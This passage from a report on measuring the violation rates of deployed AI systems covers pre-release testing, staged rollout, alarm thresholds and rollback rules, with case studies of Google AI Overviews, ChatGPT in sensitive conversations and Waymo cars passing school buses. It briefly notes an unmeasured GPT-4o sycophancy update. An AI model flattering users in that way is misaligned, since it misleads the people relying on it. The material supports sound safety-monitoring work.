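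Suppose the team is 99% sure that the program works as argued, and suppose the program blocks nothing if the argument is wrong. If the model's rate is 1 in 1,000, the average rate is at least 1% of that, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the tolerance. The team could lower this to 1 in 1 million by becoming 99.9% sure, but few people can honestly claim that much confidence in a chain of assumptions. It could also test the model on 30,000 questions. If none of the answers gave a lethal dose, the upper limit on the model's rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, and a 1% doubt about the program would add only 1 in 1 million to the average rate.

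The calculation is only a guide, because it treats the tested limit as the model's real rate and ignores failures that occur while the program works. But it shows why a safety case needs both test data and argument. A modest test limits the harm if the argument is wrong, and the argument supports a claim that no practical test could.

### The dispute over numbers

Engineers disagree about whether a figure such as 1 in 1 million still means anything when it rests partly on judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe respected practitioners who oppose assigning probabilities to design faults at all. These critics consider such figures impossible to establish, a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices: relax the requirements to a level that tests can demonstrate, or give up on measuring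 reliability by experiment.

Standards also differ on how to assess software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation guidance that excludes methods for predicting it, on the grounds that their results did not justify confidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

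Aviation's safety record is the best argument for relying on careful engineering without a demonstrated failure rate. The National Academies put the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would on average go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The industry achieved this without first proving its software's failure rate by testing.

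However, the pharmacy cannot assume that a careful process would give it a similar record. The National Academies note that established methods for assuring software are generally incompatible with machine learning, which does not start from a specification. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve reliability, even for ordinary software.

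They defend numerical claims because engineers who disagree about which practices are safer are disagreeing about how often accidents will happen. They count it as a benefit if a calculation shows that there is little reason for confidence before release. They also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that nobody can support a claim stricter than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible since 1993, but doubts about the test equipment and the judge now matter more.

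Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. He also argues that engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger case, if the team shows where its number comes from. Refusing to give a figure would not reduce the risk to customers, and it would make the decision harder to challenge. But claiming 1 in 1 million would be misleading if tests had shown only 1 in 1,000. The pharmacy should publish both figures, explain what it thinks accounts for the difference and say how sure it is of this.

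If the team cannot defend the explanation, it can openly accept a less strict tolerance or restrict the assistant. Littlewood and Strigini regard the first option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. For lethal doses, restriction looks like the better choice. Sending the most dangerous 1% of questions to pharmacists for eight years would take no more of their time than checking 3 million answers once.

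## Measuring the violation rate after release

In its first month the pharmacy assistant will answer a million real questions, far more than pharmacists could check beforehand. No sample could represent real use better, because customers will have asked these questions themselves. But every violation the team learns from has already reached a customer. The team can limit the harm by starting with few customers and by deciding in advance what evidence will make it stop.

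### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and raises the share only while the results stay acceptable. Suppose the pharmacy starts with 500 questions a day, 1.5% of its traffic, and spends two weeks at each of four stages. The table assumes that the assistant is much worse than its tests suggested: 0.3% of answers give an excessive dose, and 30 answers per million give a potentially lethal dose.

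| Share of traffic | Questions in two weeks | Excessive doses | Potentially lethal doses | Chance of meeting a kind of question that makes up 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7,000 | 21 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 10% | 47,000 | 140 | 1.4 | 37% |
| 50% | 233,000 | 700 | 7 | 90% |
| 100% | 467,000 | 1,400 | 14 | 99% |

The first stage is large enough to reveal the ordinary excessive doses. Pharmacists can read all 7,000 answers and would find about 21 violations, where the tolerance allows 7. They would probably see no lethal dose and few of the rare kinds of question, which appear in large numbers only when many more customers use the assistant. A staged release therefore limits how many customers are exposed to common faults before the team finds them, but it can't make discovering the rare faults safe.

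The team should pick the first customers at random instead of asking for volunteers. If the other customers keep the old version, the team can compare the two versions over the same days, so that a wave of difficult questions in flu season isn't mistaken for a fault in the new version. These steps only help if the team measures the critical condition at each stage. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy when it tried its GPT-4o update on a small share of users.

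When a new version repairs a fault, releasing it in stages leaves customers on the old version exposed to that fault until the last stage.

### Random review and complaints

After release, pharmacists can estimate the violation rate by checking a random sample of logged answers. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation similarly uses graded samples of real traffic to check its forecasts.

Complaints and incident reports do not give a violation rate by themselves, because customers report a violation only if they notice it and take the trouble to write. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions in a month and gives 1,000 excessive doses, and one in 200 of the customers affected complains. The chain receives five complaints, and dividing five by a million would underestimate the violation rate by a factor of 200. If ten complaints arrive the next month, the rate may have doubled, or a news story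 may have made customers more alert.

But complaints can come from any answer, while a review of 500 answers a day covers only 1.5% of the traffic. If the rate of lethal doses rose to 30 in 1 million, two weeks of random review would have an 81% chance of finding none, even though about 14 customers would have received one. A single complaint, such as a call from a poison centre, could reveal the problem.

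Confirmed reports also set a lower limit on the violation rate, because customers can't report more violations than occurred. Suppose pharmacists confirm three reports of lethal doses among the first 100,000 questions. If the violation rate were at the tolerance of 1 in 1 million, the chance of three or more violations would be about 1 in 6,500, so the team can conclude that the assistant exceeds the tolerance without knowing how many cases went unreported. A month with no reports doesn't show that the assistant meets the tolerance, because there may have been lethal doses that nobody recognised.

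### An alarm at 13 violations

The team can base decisions on random review once it sets the number of violations that will count as an alarm. A pharmacist who spends one minute on each answer can review 500 in a full working day. Two weeks of daily review cover 7,000 answers, and an assistant with a violation rate exactly at the 0.1% tolerance would average 7 violations among them.

The actual number varies by chance. When violations are rare and independent, the probability of finding exactly *k* of them when the average is *m* is approximately

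*m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ / *k*!

Adding this up from *k* = 0 to 12 with *m* = 7 gives 97.3%. An alarm at 13 or more violations therefore goes off falsely about 3% of the time. If the violation rate triples, *m* is 21 and the same sum is 2.5%, so the alarm catches the change about 98% of the time.

An alarm threshold of 10 would give a false alarm 17% of the time. Raising the threshold to 16 would reduce that to 0.2%, but the alarm would then miss a tripled rate 11% of the time.

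| True violation rate | Average violations found in two weeks | Chance of an alarm | Excessive doses given to customers in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3.5 | under 0.01% | 233 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 3% | 467 |
| 0.2% | 14 | 64% | 933 |
| 0.3% | 21 | 98% | 1,400 |

The alarm is less likely to catch a doubled rate, which has a 13% chance of going undetected for two fortnights in a row. If the pharmacists miss one violation in five, the chance of catching a tripled rate in one fortnight falls to about 85%.

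False alarms also accumulate. If an assistant's violation rate is exactly at the tolerance, checking separate two-week periods for a year has about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. Recalculating a running two-week total every day will produce more, because each check is another chance to cross the alarm threshold by luck. Repeated looks at an acceptance test are misleading for the same reason, and sequential tests offer a similar remedy here.

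The team can react as soon as the pharmacists find the thirteenth violation, even if the fortnight has not ended. At the tripled rate, this would take about nine days on average. The pharmacists read 1.5% of the answers, so each violation they find represents about 67 in real use, and by the thirteenth, customers have received about 870 excessive doses. The total is about the same at any violation rate, because at a higher rate excessive doses accumulate faster but the pharmacists also find the thirteenth violation sooner. If one excessive dose in 1,000 puts someone in hospital, as the team assumed when it set the tolerance, these doses would cause about one admission.

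In the first stage of a staged release, the same pharmacists read every answer, so customers have received only thirteen violations when the pharmacists find the thirteenth. The alarm is as sensitive as it would be after a full release, but it goes off after 1/67 as much harm.

An overall alarm can still miss a failure confined to one group, so the team should also count violations separately for each group that has its own tolerance, such as babies.

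### Evidence from earlier versions

Monitoring data describe only the version that produced them, so the team should start a new count with each version. Suppose the assistant runs for a year at a violation rate of 0.05%, and an update then raises the rate to 0.3%. After another month, the average over all 13 months is only 0.07%, well within the tolerance. How much of the old evidence the team can keep depends on what the update changed.

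| Change | What the team can still use | What it must test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Records of what customers ask | Every critical condition, with new answers, and the judge's error rates |
| New instructions to the same model | The same records, and verdicts on doses that stay the same | Every critical condition, including those the edit did not concern |
| New user group | Results for familiar kinds of question, with new weights | The group's own questions, in its own wording |
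| New label for a medicine | Results for other medicines | All answers about that medicine, including those marked correct |

Even a small change to the assistant's instructions, or *prompt*, deserves a test, because the prompt is part of the input to every answer. For example, a line asking for shorter replies could make the assistant stop asking for a child's age.

Monitoring can reduce the work needed for the new test. Suppose pharmacists have reviewed 7,000 answers in the past two weeks, and nobody used those questions to write the new instructions. The team runs the questions again, and a program compares the new doses with the old ones. If 200 differ, pharmacists check only those, which takes about three hours instead of 117. The verdicts on the rest still apply if the dose, timing and label are unchanged. This saves less work after a change of model, which may alter many more answers.

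If the chain rents its model, the supplier might update it without notice. The chain should ask for a fixed version and rerun a standard set of questions every day to detect any change.

### Responses fixed in advance

At the tripled rate, every day spent debating whether to act on an alarm means another 100 excessive doses. After the thirteenth violation, someone can always argue that two of them were borderline. The pharmacy could avoid that argument by writing down three responses before release and naming the person who must carry them out.

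- **Investigate.** Whenever a pharmacist confirms an excessive dose, the team searches the logs within one working day for similar questions and answers.
- **Restrict.** If several violations share a medicine or a patient group, or if one answer gives a potentially lethal dose, the website sends all such questions to a pharmacist from the same day.
- **Roll back.** If the alarm goes off and no restriction would remove most of the violations, the chain returns to the previous version.

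One lethal dose in a month does not show that the rate exceeds the tolerance of 1 in 1 million, which allows an average of one a month. Restricting questions about a single medicine would still do much less harm than a second lethal dose.

Rolling back works only if the new version caused the violations and the chain has kept the old one. If the violations come from questions about a newly approved medicine, the old version may be just as bad, so the chain should restrict those questions or switch the assistant off. The team should repair the new version and repeat the acceptance test before restoring it.

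Waymo has restricted its cars in this way while its engineers worked on repairs, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, has published two examples. In the first, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, before a full remedy existed (NHTSA, 2026). In the second, cars could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair. Waymo then installed the repair in stages between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

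### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and placed above the search results. Within about a week, people were sharing absurd examples, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In its reply, *AI Overviews*, Google reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that showed an Overview.

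This rate is very low, but it does not measure how often Overviews gave dangerous advice. Google counted potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, and did not say whether that included the glue advice. A false but inoffensive answer about a medicine might not count either. Google mentions the figure while describing how it monitors feedback and external reports, but does not explain how it found the violations. If it relied on reports, 1 in 7 million is the rate of detected violations, and the true rate could be much higher.

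The denominator, unique queries, is also unusual. Each query presumably counts once however many people type it, so a bad answer to a popular question would weigh no more than one that a single person saw. Google gave no separate rate for health questions, where errors matter most. It said Overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets in its tests, but it published no figure.

Google tested Overviews before launch on samples of typical queries and a share of live search traffic. Those tests were unlikely to include "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had asked before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious pages discuss the question, and the Overview drew on a satirical one. Publicity then changed the input distribution, as people made up nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Many of the screenshots were fake, so incident reports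 need checking before anyone counts them.

Google responded partly by restricting the product, showing Overviews for fewer kinds of query and adding protections for health. Soon afterwards, 9to5Google (2024) reported research that found Overviews on only about 15% of searches. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* cites data from the company BrightEdge in which the share fell from 11% to 7% during June. The decline had begun in April, before the launch, so the viral errors cannot explain all of it. Showing fewer Overviews reduces how many errors reach people, but these figures don't measure how often the remaining Overviews were wrong.

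### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, estimates how often three kinds of rare conversation occur.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
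| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The Decoder calculates that, among about 800 million weekly users, these small percentages correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

These shares describe what users wrote, so they are values of *p* in the formula for the violation rate. Judging safety also requires *v*, the chance that ChatGPT gives a bad answer. OpenAI published only the relative change in *v*. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

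If it was the former, unsatisfactory answers about suicide would make up about 2 in 100,000 of all messages, but about 1 in 29 answers to people with signs of suicidal thoughts would fall short of what OpenAI wants. The rate within sensitive conversations matters more here than the overall rate.

OpenAI also reports scores on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each category. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers complied with its guidelines, up from 77%. These scores do not give the missing *v*, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers.

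Even the shares in the table are uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect more real cases, and it expects the estimates to change as its methods and users change. Clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was unsatisfactory.

Later updates still give no violation rate from live use. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but gives no new shares. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. Both figures again come from difficult internal tests.

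The May update identifies a problem with the unit of exposure. Some warning signs appear only over a long conversation or across several conversations, and a request that looks innocent alone may be dangerous in light of earlier ones. A reviewer who draws single messages at random would mark the answers to such requests as acceptable, however many messages the sample contained.

### Waymo and school buses

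US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo explains one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could classify a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus as obstructing it, and make the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

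Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). All of those miles came before the August software release, so they could not show how the release changed the system's driving. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the school bus episode undermines safety claims based on accumulated miles, because other versions of the software drove most of the miles.

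NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October with one known incident, a media report from Atlanta. Because the cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, the agency considered other incidents very likely. The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to look through footage from its buses, all 519 of which carried cameras. Its drivers had reported no violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the footage showed 20 by early December. In cities without bus cameras, a lack of reports would have been very weak evidence that no violations had occurred.

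Waymo's monitoring found an incident on 22 September, and its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing an increase in such incidents. Waymo installed the repair in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

Police in Austin recorded four more violations between 11 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a test with two cars, but this was only a four-hour spot check. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed.

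The January incident had a different cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a car that stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A monitoring team that counted only recurrences of the original software fault would have missed this case, although the car violated the same condition.

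Waymo could have restricted its cars, as it later did for floods and construction zones. The Austin district asked it to stop operating while school buses were running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and refused. Koopman thinks Waymo should have kept its cars away from stopped school buses until it solved the problem. That seems right, since Waymo had not yet shown a low violation rate after the repair and the district was willing to say when the buses ran.

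Waymo answered the criticism by saying that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Even if accurate, this overall rate does not show how often the cars passed stopped buses. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the cars stop for buses. NHTSA counted 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year nationwide, so a small fleet could break this law for years without killing a child.

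A useful rate would divide the number of illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses that the cars met. NHTSA asked for the second number for each vehicle in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Publicly, Waymo's safety chief mentioned only "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as quoted in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). If this meant between 2,000 and 9,000 a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks would amount to one per 1,200 to 5,300 encounters. The true rate was probably higher, because many buses have no cameras and some encounters may have been with moving buses.

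Koopman compares violations per car instead. Austin had recorded 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, and Koopman estimates roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day. If it meets 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two have about the same violation rate per encounter.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the repair, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. The repair therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. If there had been 10 incidents in the 8 weeks before the repair and 20 in the 50 weeks after it, two-thirds would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen from 1.25 to 0.4. According to Bot Mutiny's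 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total is confidential in the agency's filing, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual weekly rates.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Citations depend on cameras or police catching violations, and cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer, so this count too should be compared with the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Waymo could report that number for each software version, along with how many of those buses its cars passed illegally.
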